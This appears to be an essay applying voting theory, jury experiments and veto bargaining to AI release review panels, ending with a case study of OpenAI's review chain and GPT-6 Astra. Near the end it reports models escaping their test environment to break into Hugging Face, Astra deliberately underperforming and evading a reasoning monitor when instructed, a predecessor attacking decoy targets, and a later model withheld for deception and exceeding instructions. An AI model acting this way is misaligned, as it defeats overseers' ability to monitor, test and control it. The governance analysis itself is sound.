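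In the same calculation for the panel of five, suppose half the proposed systems are unsafe, both mistakes are equally bad, and release requires all five votes. Reviewers whose evidence suggests a system is unsafe then vote yes about 56% of the time. The panel approves 11.1% of unsafe systems, compared with 0.03% in the earlier table, and refuses 37.2% of safe ones. A simple majority does better on both counts, with error rates of 5.8% each.

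The reviewers in this example are compensating for a rule they think is too strict for the stakes. If 10% of systems are unsafe and all five reviewers consider a mistaken approval at least 576 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, they have no reason to vote against their evidence. Unanimity becomes the best of the four rules at the same ratio.

A single veto holder faces a weaker version of the temptation to vote against their own evidence. The senior reviewer's vote matters only if at least two of the four colleagues vote yes, which they do for 97% of safe systems and 18% of unsafe ones. If half the systems are unsafe, a senior reviewer whose own evidence looks bad should still conclude that, in those cases, the system is 57% likely to be safe. If mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals are equally bad, the reviewer would then approve the system instead of vetoing it.

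### What people did in jury experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups facing a decision like a jury's. They varied group size (three or six), the votes needed to convict (a majority or all) and whether members could deliberate first. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

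Under unanimity, groups of three convicted the innocent in 19% of cases and groups of six in only 3%, although theory predicted that the larger groups would do so more often. Çelebi and Penczynski compare these rates with equilibrium predictions of 16% and 21%, which they calculated for evidence that is right two-thirds of the time.

They then ran their own experiment with 96 people at the University of Mannheim. A computer or an experimenter chose a red or blue urn, whose colour stood for guilt or innocence. Each juror saw one ball, which matched the urn's colour two-thirds of the time. Two people played each juror, so that their messages to each other would reveal their reasoning. A correct group decision paid €2 and a wrong one 20 cents.

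When each ball went back into the urn before the next draw, jurors in groups of three who saw an "innocent" ball voted guilty 32% of the time, exactly as predicted. In groups of six, such jurors voted guilty 36% of the time, compared with a predicted 66%. These larger groups convicted the innocent in only 2% of cases.

The messages suggest why. In about half of those the researchers classified, the juror simply assumed that the urn matched their own ball. In another 29%, the juror considered when their vote would matter. Jurors in larger groups reasoned less deeply on average. Under unanimity, one juror who votes on the evidence is enough to prevent a conviction, and a larger group is more likely to include such a juror.

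A review panel that requires unanimity would probably perform somewhere between the two theoretical extremes. If reviewers whose evidence suggested a system was unsafe still voted yes 35% of the time, close to the rate in Mannheim, the panel of five would approve 2.5% of unsafe systems and refuse 50% of safe ones. People who review AI systems know one another and have more at stake than €2, so their rate could be quite different.

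### Discussion before the vote

Real juries and review panels usually talk before they vote. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (1997) added a non-binding straw poll before the final vote to the jury model. If jurors want the same outcome in the same circumstances, they can report their evidence honestly in the poll and then all vote for whichever verdict the combined evidence supports. Coughlan found that, under these conditions, unanimity makes errors less likely than any alternative rule.

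If the five reviewers were like-minded and discussed their evidence honestly, the formal voting rule would hardly matter. If mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals were equally bad and half the systems were unsafe, all five would vote for release whenever at least three had favourable evidence. The panel would then err in 5.8% of cases whether it decided by majority, required unanimity or allowed a veto.

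Coughlan obtained a similar result without discussion among jurors by requiring unanimity for either verdict and allowing a mistrial otherwise. This fits AI releases less well because deadlock on a review panel often amounts to a refusal, while a mistrial leaves the question open.

*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) points out that the result for discussion depends on members having very similar preferences. It also cites Austen-Smith and Feddersen's finding that honest information sharing is especially hard when members have vetoes and are unsure of each other's preferences. For instance, a reviewer who has a minor doubt and expects the senior reviewer to block the release over it may not mention it. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than people had thought.

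Bouton and colleagues propose a three-way ballot on which each member can consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if it has enough consents and no vetoes. In their example, three people have evidence that is right two-thirds of the time. About 88% of the time, they reach the decision that their combined evidence supports under ordinary unanimity. With the three-way ballot they can always reach it, because a member with mildly unfavourable evidence can dissent without blocking the proposal.

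A company could give its senior reviewer the same choice, with an ordinary no for doubts and a separate veto for findings that outweigh everything the colleagues have seen, which is a demanding standard. Evidence that is right 80% of the time favours the correct answer by 4 to 1, so favourable evidence from four independent colleagues multiplies the odds that a system is safe by 4⁴, or 256. If half the systems are unsafe and mistaken approvals and refusals are equally bad, the senior reviewer should overrule four colleagues who all support approval only on a finding at least 256 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one.

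## How a veto shapes what is proposed, and what happens with three options

So far the panel has voted on a fixed proposal, but the product team chooses what to ask for. If it knows that the senior reviewer can block a release, it will adjust its request before anyone votes. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out the consequences for local spending referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law applies.

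### What the reviewer will accept

In an AI version of this agenda-setter model, the possible outcomes lie on a scale of safeguards from 0 (open release) to 10 (no release). The proposer wants 2 and makes a single offer. The senior reviewer accepts or vetoes it, and a veto means no release. Each side knows what the other wants and prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal.

For a senior reviewer who wants 7, no release is three steps away. Anything from 4 up is at least as good as no release, so the proposer offers 4 and the reviewer accepts. For a reviewer who wants 6, no release is four steps away, so the reviewer accepts 2, the level the proposer wanted. In general, a reviewer who wants *p* accepts anything from 2 × *p* − 10 up, and the proposer offers that level or 2, whichever is higher.

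Under these assumptions, nobody uses the veto, because the proposer never makes an offer that would fail. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) concludes that one can't infer how much power the veto gives from the number of vetoes. If an AI company's senior reviewer has never blocked a release, the product team may have written every proposal to avoid that reviewer's likely objections, or the reviewer may want 6 or less, in which case the team gets whatever it asks for.

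Suppose a senior reviewer wants 7 and the other four panel members want 3, 4, 5 and 6. All four would accept 2 rather than no release, so without a veto the proposer gets 2, even if a release needs four votes. Giving the senior reviewer a veto raises the outcome to 4. If the other four can override the veto unanimously, the outcome returns to 2. The override removes the veto's whole effect here, although the same override barely changed how often the senior reviewer was decisive in the voting-power calculation.

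The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone who must agree before the status quo can change a "veto player". In his theory, change becomes harder as the distance between veto players grows, and a new veto player whose position lies between those of the existing ones makes no difference. The team proposing a release is also a veto player, since it can decline to ask for one. If the head of security gets a second veto and wants 5, which lies between the existing positions of 2 and 7, the team still offers 4. If the head of security wants 8, the offer rises to 6, but power indices don't measure this difference between the two cases.

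### What happens after a refusal

The reviewer's bargaining position depends on the default. The table keeps the proposer at 2 and the reviewer at 7.

| Default if the reviewer refuses the offer | What the reviewer accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no release) | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 7 | Only 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 5, because the two sides cannot agree on a change |
| 0 (open release) | Anything | 2 |

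In the last row, the launch goes ahead without safeguards unless the two sides agree on some. The reviewer can reject a package of safeguards but cannot stop the launch, so rejecting one leads to the outcome the reviewer likes least. The proposer gets 2.

The top rows are more surprising because the stricter default leads to weaker safeguards. If the default is no release, the system is released with safeguards at 4, but if the default is a tightly limited release at 8, the outcome is 6. The reviewer dislikes no release more than a limited release, so they will concede more to avoid it.

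Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in public spending. When a highway department proposes to replace a bridge, voters will agree to spend more if the old one is in worse condition. Oregon school boards could levy, without a vote, an amount based on the district's 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would end up spending more, though they had yet to test this. They also warned that zero-base budgeting, which requires agencies to justify every programme's whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain.

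An AI company could use this result by making limited release the default. That would help any reviewer who wants between 6 and 9 but hurt one who thinks the system is too dangerous to release at all. That reviewer could stop the release under a default of 10, but under a default of 8 the system would still go out to a few users.

### Refusing and imposing conditions

A reviewer who can impose conditions as well as refuse no longer has to wait for an acceptable offer. The reviewer who wants safeguards at 7 sets them at 7. The proposer could cancel the launch instead, but prefers to go ahead because 7 is five steps from its ideal, while no release is eight steps away.

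| Reviewer wants | Outcome if the reviewer can only refuse | Outcome if the reviewer can also impose conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |

The power to impose conditions helps a moderate reviewer most, because such a reviewer gains little or nothing from a veto alone. Some bodies have both powers, such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can require safeguards or halt a release. But the conditions must be binding. If the proposer can reject them and launch at 0, with no safeguards, the reviewer can ask for no more than 4, because the proposer would prefer 0 to anything stricter.

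A veto is also one-sided, because it doesn't help a senior reviewer who wants a more open release than the proposer does. Cameron and McCarty cite Kiewiet and McCubbins's study of US appropriations, which found that the veto gave presidents strong power to cut budgets but much less power to increase them.

A reviewer with only a veto can try to impose conditions by announcing, "I will block anything below 7." This can work only if the proposer is unsure what the reviewer would accept. If the proposer knows the reviewer would accept 4, the announcement changes nothing.

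### When the proposer can come back

Many refused systems return to the panel with more safeguards, but if both sides know what the other wants, the reviewer can't get a better offer by holding out. In the last round the proposer would offer 4, because the reviewer would accept it. The reviewer gains nothing by refusing 4 in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first offer. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that the result also holds with unlimited rounds, whether or not one side is more patient.

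A proposer who is unsure what the reviewer wants may do better by risking a veto. Suppose the proposer knows only that the reviewer wants either 5 or 7. The reviewer would accept an offer of 4 in both cases, which is two steps from the proposer's ideal of 2. A reviewer who wants 5 would also accept 2, but one who wants 7 would veto it, and no release is eight steps from the proposer's ideal. The proposer should therefore offer 2 if the chance of a veto is below 2/8, or 25%. If the stricter possibility is 8 instead of 7, the safe offer is 6, which is four steps from the ideal, so the proposer should offer 2 if the chance of a veto is below 50%. Vetoes become more likely as the expected disagreement grows.

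Now suppose the proposer can make a second offer after a veto, but a veto has a 60% chance of ending the project. Opening with 2 and falling back to 4 is worthwhile if the chance of facing the stricter reviewer is below about 36%, up from 25% with a single offer. A reviewer who wants 5 accepts the first offer because the risk of losing the release is too high. If a veto had less than a 50% chance of ending the project, that reviewer would have a reason to veto 2 in the hope of getting 4. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto, in which the reviewer blocks a proposal they prefer to the default.

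Cameron's research on US presidents suggests that bargaining is tougher over important bills, because Congress is likely to bring them back after a veto. Presidents veto these bills more often, and Congress makes smaller concessions when it passes them again. By the same logic, a review board should refuse a company's main new model more often than a minor product, and win smaller concessions each time, though no company has published the votes needed to test this.

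A reviewer can also threaten a veto before the proposer makes an offer. The reviewer loses nothing by making a threat, so one who wants 5 has an incentive to claim to want 7. In a model by Matthews, threats can still convey some information, because a reviewer who is happy with the proposer's plan may do better by admitting it. The proposer then concedes more to reviewers who threaten. Cameron and McCarty report that records of veto threats by US presidents from Truman to Clinton strongly support this model.

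### Committees with a veto holder in the laboratory

Most experiments on veto power ask a committee to divide money. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, showed that in theory members without a veto get nothing when they bargain with someone who has one. Winter also examined two ways to reduce the veto holder's power: setting a deadline and adding members without a veto.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared committees with and without a veto holder. When a proposal failed, the money being divided shrank by 50% in urgent committees and by 5% in the others (Sung, 2007, *Essays on veto bargaining games*). Committees with a veto holder took longer to agree, and proposals by veto holders won less support than those by other members. Compared with members of committees without a veto holder, veto holders held out for larger shares and their colleagues settled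 for smaller ones.

The veto gave its holder the most power when the holder could also make proposals. Sung therefore suggested limiting veto holders' ability to propose, for instance by not letting them chair committees. A company goes against this suggestion if it makes its senior reviewer both chair and veto holder.

Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied committees where each agreement becomes the default for the next round. The 96 students worked in groups of three, dividing 60 tokens (worth $2) each round. Each student wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one at random. It passed if the veto holder and at least one other member voted for it; otherwise the previous division stood. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing in "patient" committees and a 50% chance in "impatient" ones.

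The veto holder's average share rose from round to round, and it rose faster in impatient committees. Veto holders received at least 40 of the 60 tokens in 43% of rounds in impatient committees and in 36% in patient ones. After reaching that level, they kept it in the next round at least 97% of the time.

Nearly equal divisions lasted longer than Nunnari had predicted. They survived from one round to the next 80% of the time in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones. This fits a rival theory in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, in which patient members without a veto protect each other's shares if they start with large enough shares.

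Everyone in these experiments wanted more money, whereas reviewers share an interest in a good decision, so the percentages don't carry over to AI releases, though the advantage of being able to propose probably does. In Nunnari's theory, a veto holder who can never make proposals keeps their starting share. The experiment did not test that case, which is the closest to a senior reviewer who can only refuse.

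Other experiments suggest that proposers are more cautious than the agenda-setter model implies. In ultimatum games, one person proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers typically offer more than the theory predicts, and people sometimes reject low offers that would leave them better off. A reviewer who wants 7 might also turn down an offer of exactly 4. *Why do People Veto?* (2000) compared three strengths of veto and found that proposers feared stronger vetoes, while veto holders cared only about having a veto, not how strong it was.

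### The chair's paradox

A casting vote can leave its holder worse off. In 1969, Robin Farquharson described how this can happen in a committee of three whose members disagree about three options. In a review board's case, the options are to release a system, give it a limited release, or hold it.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Release | Limited release | Hold |
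| Second member | Limited release | Hold | Release |
| Third member | Hold | Release | Limited release |

All three vote at the same time, and the option with the most votes wins. If each option gets one vote, the chair's choice wins. When everyone votes for their favourite, the result is therefore a release.

Now suppose the members vote strategically. If the other two agree, the chair's vote makes no difference, and if they disagree, the option the chair votes for wins. So the chair can never do better than to vote for release.

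The third member can predict this. When the chair votes for release, the result is either release or an option the other two both support. Limited release is the third member's last choice, so the third member votes to hold.

The second member can predict how the other two will vote. A vote for limited release would create a three-way tie, which the chair would break in favor of release, the second member's last choice. A vote to hold would create a two-to-one majority for holding, the second member's second choice. The second member therefore votes to hold, and the board adopts the chair's last choice.

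The chair would do better to give the casting vote away. If the second member had it, limited release would win a tie. The third member prefers release to limited release, so they would join the chair in voting for release, and it would win.

### When the paradox holds

If every ranking of the three options were equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a circular disagreement like this one. Three-way splits do occur, as on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee in August 2025, but a circular disagreement also requires someone to rank the middle option last. The third member might do so, for example, because they think a limited release gives a few customers a powerful system while preventing outside researchers from checking it. If the third member instead ranked limited release second, a majority would prefer it to each of the other options, and the second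 and third members could probably agree on it after a short discussion.

The paradox also requires the members to know each other's preferences, reason strategically and expect the others to do the same. In *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, Alós-Ferrer (2022) found that even then the prediction depends on the method used to select among equilibria. If a stable result only has to withstand small random mistakes, the chair may get either the best or the worst outcome. If one also assumes that people make mistakes less often when the mistakes would harm them more, only the worst outcome remains.

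Granic and Wagner used these preferences in the two experiments in which they observed deference to the chair. The chair's favourite option won 56% of the votes held in the first experiment and 48% in the second, although the theory predicted it would never win. The chair's last choice won 40% and 45%. In the first experiment, the third member lost about €4 per vote in expected winnings by siding with the chair. That member was initially 36 percentage points more likely to do so if the chair had earned the role than if it had been assigned at random. The difference had disappeared by the fourth vote, so a standing review panel may also become less deferential with experience.

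A chair can benefit when the other members do not know what the chair wants. Granic's *The Bayesian chair voting game* shows that the chair's favourite then wins in some equilibria, and laboratory results closely matched the theory. A senior reviewer who has voted on many releases would find it hard to hide their preferences.

Discussion may also remove the paradox. The chair and the second member both prefer limited release to holding the system, so the chair could promise to vote for limited release. But if the second member voted for it too, the chair could break the promise, vote for release and win the three-way tie. The second member therefore needs a reason to trust the chair. Open voting solves this if the chair goes first. The chair votes for limited release, the second member does the same, and the chair gets their second choice instead of their last.

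The panel could also vote on two options at a time. With three members and two options, nobody can force a tie, so the casting vote has no effect. But the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Second vote | Result if members vote for their favourites | Result if they vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or limited release | Winner against hold | Hold | Limited release |
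| Release or hold | Winner against limited release | Limited release | Release |
| Limited release or hold | Winner against release | Release | Hold |

A chair who sets the order and knows how the others will vote can always get a release. In an experiment reported in Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, chairs ordered a series of separate proposals to their own advantage. The other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

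An AI review panel might naturally decide whether to release a system before discussing the conditions. With the preferences above, strategic voting then leads to a hold. The second member expects the chair and the third member to choose an open release over a limited one, so the second member votes against any release. If the panel settles the conditions first and then votes on whether to go ahead, the chair backs limited release because an open one would fail that vote, and limited release wins.

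## OpenAI's review chain and the power to halt a release

At OpenAI, staff work out which safeguards a model needs, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules for both steps, and the chair of the company's safety committee has testified in court about how the committee used its powers. These sources make OpenAI the best-documented case, though the public still can't tell who made most of its release decisions.

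The company published the first version of the framework in December 2023. It already set up the SAG and limited development and deployment based on a model's risk level (AGORA database entry, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). Version 2, published in April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and introduced two reports that are now used to review a model. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but the 2025 version was still the latest when GPT-6 Astra came up for release.

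### From test results to a recommendation

Staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can decide from this report whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or it can ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

The Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk would remain. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The SAG then recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Otherwise, it can ask for more evidence that they work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of deployment that would be enough.

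Even the least favourable of the three findings includes a way to release the model. OpenAI wants the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. In the agenda-setter model, vetoes happened because the proposer had to guess how strict the reviewer was. Here the SAG tells the product team roughly the mildest safeguards it would accept, but the team still has to guess whether the chief executive will insist on them.

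| Step | Who acts | What the 2025 framework allows |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | SAG | Find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research |
| Safeguards Report | SAG | Recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend further safeguards |
| Release decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Approve or reject the recommendation, accept the remaining risk and decide whether to launch |
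| Oversight | SSC | Review decisions and require reports |
| Reversal | Board of directors | Reverse a decision or order a different course |

### What the SAG and its chair can settle

The framework calls the chief executive or their delegate "OpenAI Leadership". Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. A chief executive who dislikes a member's advice can therefore decline to reappoint that member when the term ends.

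The framework does not specify how many members the SAG has, how many must attend or how they vote. It states only that the chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG". This could mean that the chair decides when the members cannot agree, or that the chair sets the SAG's position whatever the other members think. Under the second reading, the chair of a five-member panel would decide the outcome in all 16 possible combinations of the other four members' votes, and none of those members could change the outcome by voting differently.

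Under the first reading, the chair has something close to a casting vote. Because the SAG chooses among three findings, even a full panel of five can split two, two and one. If each member picked a finding at random, 90 of the 243 possible combinations of votes, or 37%, would split this way. Such splits are probably rarer in practice, because asking for more evidence is a natural compromise between the other two findings.

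Either way, the chair controls only a recommendation. The SAG does make the final decision on a few earlier matters, such as whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds are based and decides when a model that may be near the Critical level needs deeper testing.

The SAG cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice. Under the framework it has no ability to "filibuster", so if it reaches no view, leadership can decide without it. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the SAG can review a report on a fast track while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. The chair cannot use this procedure to stop a model alone.

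OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could find out that leadership had overruled it. The public gets an explanation of the release decision, but the framework does not require it to include the SAG's recommendation.

The SAG's role also rests on a policy that the company can rewrite. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law, though OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the new framework leaves out the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. Breaking the new framework can bring penalties in California, but ignoring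 the SAG would not obviously do so. Some critics already accuse OpenAI of violating the Californian law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### From a power to reverse to a power to halt

Under the 2025 framework, the SSC can review leadership's decisions and demand information, but the power to reverse those decisions belongs to the full board. As the framework is worded, the board could stop a release that the chief executive had approved or order one that the chief executive had refused.

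OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. The company turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and set conditions for allowing it. OpenAI accepted California's conditions in the state Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitments to Delaware.

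The SSC stays in the nonprofit. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can still attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

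The clause about thresholds matters because the framework requires safeguards only for models that have crossed one. A model just below the High level can be released without them, and the SAG would normally recommend no further action, but the SSC can still stop the release. Delaware's list does not let the committee release a model that leadership wants to hold, so the new power is a veto combined with the power to impose conditions.

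In the voting model, the SAG, leadership, and the board or SSC count as three voters who each favour or oppose a release. Each voter faces four possible combinations of the other two votes.

| Rule | SAG decisive | Leadership decisive | Board or SSC decisive | Patterns ending in release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership decides and nobody can reverse it | 0/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 4/8 |
| The board can reverse any decision (2025 framework) | 0/4 | 0/4 | 4/4 | 4/8 |
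| The SSC can halt a release but not force one (2025 agreements) | 0/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/8 |

The middle row gives leadership no power, which is absurd as a description of OpenAI. The result comes from assuming that the board forms its own view of every release and acts on it, but a board that meets a few times a year will not intervene in most decisions.

The same problem affects the last row. Suppose the SSC examines only one release in five and lets the rest through, and that the SSC and leadership are each as likely to favour a release as to oppose it. The committee is then decisive for 10% of proposed releases and leadership for 90%. The power the veto gives the committee therefore depends heavily on how often it examines releases.

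### The committee's missing voting rule

The SSC's voting rule is not public. Neither the framework nor Delaware's list gives a quorum, a required majority or a way to break ties. The committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

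When OpenAI reorganised the SSC in 2024, The Decoder listed four members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and still held the post in September 2026. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

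A tie on the four-member committee blocks a release if releasing requires three approvals, but lets it through if halting requires three objections. The last column of the table assumes that each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting.

| Rule for a committee of four | Patterns in which the committee stops the release | Chance of a stop if each member is 10% likely to object |
|---|---|---|
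| A release needs three approvals | 11/16 | 5.2% |
| The majority decides and the chair breaks ties | 8/16 | 2.8% |
| A halt needs three objections | 5/16 | 0.4% |

The same four people would stop about fourteen times as many releases under the first rule as under the third. The public descriptions suggest different rules. An "approval right" suggests the first rule, because a release would need the committee's consent, whereas a power to "halt" suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee acts.

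The wording would matter even more if one of the four stood aside because of a conflict of interest. If a release still needed three approvals, any one of the remaining three could block it. If a halt needed three objections, all three would have to object. Under a simple majority of those voting, two votes would be enough to approve or halt a release.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its powers comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in live coverage for The Verge. Not For Private Gain quotes more of his testimony from the court transcript. Kolter said the committee had asked for information or data before its final review on many other occasions, and that these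 requests had also delayed the model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

The SSC is known to have made two formal requests. In his quoted remarks, Kolter does not identify the models, the reasons, the length of the delays or how the members voted, nor does he say whether the requests came before or after October 2025. Before then, the 2025 framework gave the full board the power to reverse a decision, so an executive who complied with an SSC request might have been deferring to the board.

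The word "requested" fits the bargaining model. An executive who expects the committee to halt a release gains little by resisting a request, so the committee may never need to issue a formal order. The lack of pushback is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because executives would also have complied readily if each request had delayed a release by only a few days. The two requests also don't establish a refusal rate, because the number of models the committee reviewed is unknown.

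The delays caused by questions may be more informative, because they suggest that, at least for some models, the launch waits for the SSC's final review. That is closer to an approval right than to a power to object. The delays also suggest that the SSC can hold up a launch by not finishing its work, which the framework forbids the SAG to do.

A single member may be able to delay a release by asking for more data, without the support of a majority. If any one of four members could do this, the release would be on time only when all four were satisfied, which is one of 16 possible voting patterns. It is unclear from Kolter's quoted testimony whether the questions came from single members or the whole committee. If they came from single members, each member has a temporary veto that would not appear in a record of votes.

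### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions on Astra followed a serious security failure. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the new security controls would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%.

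OpenAI then announced a series of decisions about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and the safety overview it published at launch. The announcements do not identify who made each decision, so the last column gives the division of labour set out in the framework.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Whose task under the rules |
|---|---|---|
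| 6 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has Critical cyber capabilities | SAG assesses the model's capabilities |
| 7 August | Internal work on Astra stops wherever it falls short of stricter security controls | Leadership, with the SAG's advice |
| 28 August | A large training run for future versions of Astra resumes | Leadership, with the SAG's advice |
| 1 September | Astra meets the Critical threshold, and its safeguards are good enough for release | SAG makes the findings, leadership accepts or rejects them |
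| 3 September | Astra goes on general release | Leadership, unless the SSC halts it |

All three announcements attribute the decisions to "we", and none mentions the SAG or the SSC. It is therefore unknown whether the SAG recommended the release, whether Altman or a delegate approved it, and whether the SSC formally cleared it or simply did not stop it.

OpenAI's published evidence could have supported more than one of the SAG's three findings. Some of it favoured release. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the exercise. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

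A cautious reviewer could have asked for more evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. That weakens any test result showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, although Astra did this only when told to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how easily the model could be monitored while working as an agent.

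OpenAI's announcements would have been the same whether the SAG weighed all this and was confident, or it asked for more testing and leadership went ahead anyway.

The framework also seems to contain an automatic veto. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version didn't specify these safeguards or controls, because OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the text before it built one. Not For Private Gain argues that the company then rated Astra Critical without updating the text, and improvised the safeguards.

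OpenAI could reply that it did specify the standards. On 7 August it listed isolated testing environments, restricted network access, encryption and monitoring for Astra, and it paused the work that did not comply. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard, which the framework does not define. Since leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, it presumably also decides when the halt ends. An automatic halt of this kind can force the chief executive to decide, but it does not give anyone else the power to do so.

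### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was prone to deception and to exceeding its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the choice to the company as a whole, and OpenAI has not made clear who decided.

The ordinary review could have produced this result. If GPT-6.1 Astra had dangerous abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra, it needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour as well as misuse. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe on misalignment because it follows instructions consistently and shows very little deception. Both arguments are weaker if the model deceives people and exceeds its instructions, so the SAG could have found the safeguards inadequate and leadership could have agreed.

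The SSC could also have stopped the model, whether or not it had crossed a threshold. Or the team that built it may have seen the test results and never asked for a release. In that case nobody used a veto, even if the team held back because it expected one.

A halt by the SSC would show that the committee can stop a flagship product against the wishes of the company's executives. A decision by the chief executive would show only that this chief executive was cautious about this model, and a successor might not be. OpenAI could settle the question by naming who made the decision, without disclosing any technical details.

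### Influence without a vote

The SAG has zero voting power under every rule considered here, because changing its recommendation never changes the outcome, whatever positions leadership and the SSC take. Yet the SAG may in practice decide most releases, because a chief executive who lacks the time or expertise to study the reports will usually follow its advice.

The measure misses this because it holds the other votes fixed, and an adviser has influence only by changing somebody else's vote. Suppose leadership follows the SAG in 90% of cases regardless of its own first impression, and the SSC lets 95% of releases through, whatever the SAG recommends. Switching the SAG's recommendation would then change the outcome for about 86% of proposed releases, although the SAG's formal power is still zero.

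A high rate of agreement would not prove that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) influences leadership's decisions. In the old European Council of Ministers, Luxembourg agreed with the outcome half the time without ever affecting it. An adviser can agree more often than that by predicting what the decider wants, and SAG members who hope for another term have a reason to do so. If OpenAI revealed that leadership had accepted 95 of the SAG's last 100 recommendations, the SAG might be running the process or merely following the chief executive's wishes. The most useful evidence would be cases in which leadership wanted to launch, the SAG advised against it, and leadership changed its mind.

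The score of zero still matters because it means that leadership can overrule the SAG when the two disagree. An advisory panel, however expert and respected, cannot protect a company against a chief executive who is determined to launch. At OpenAI, that protection has to come from the SSC or the board.

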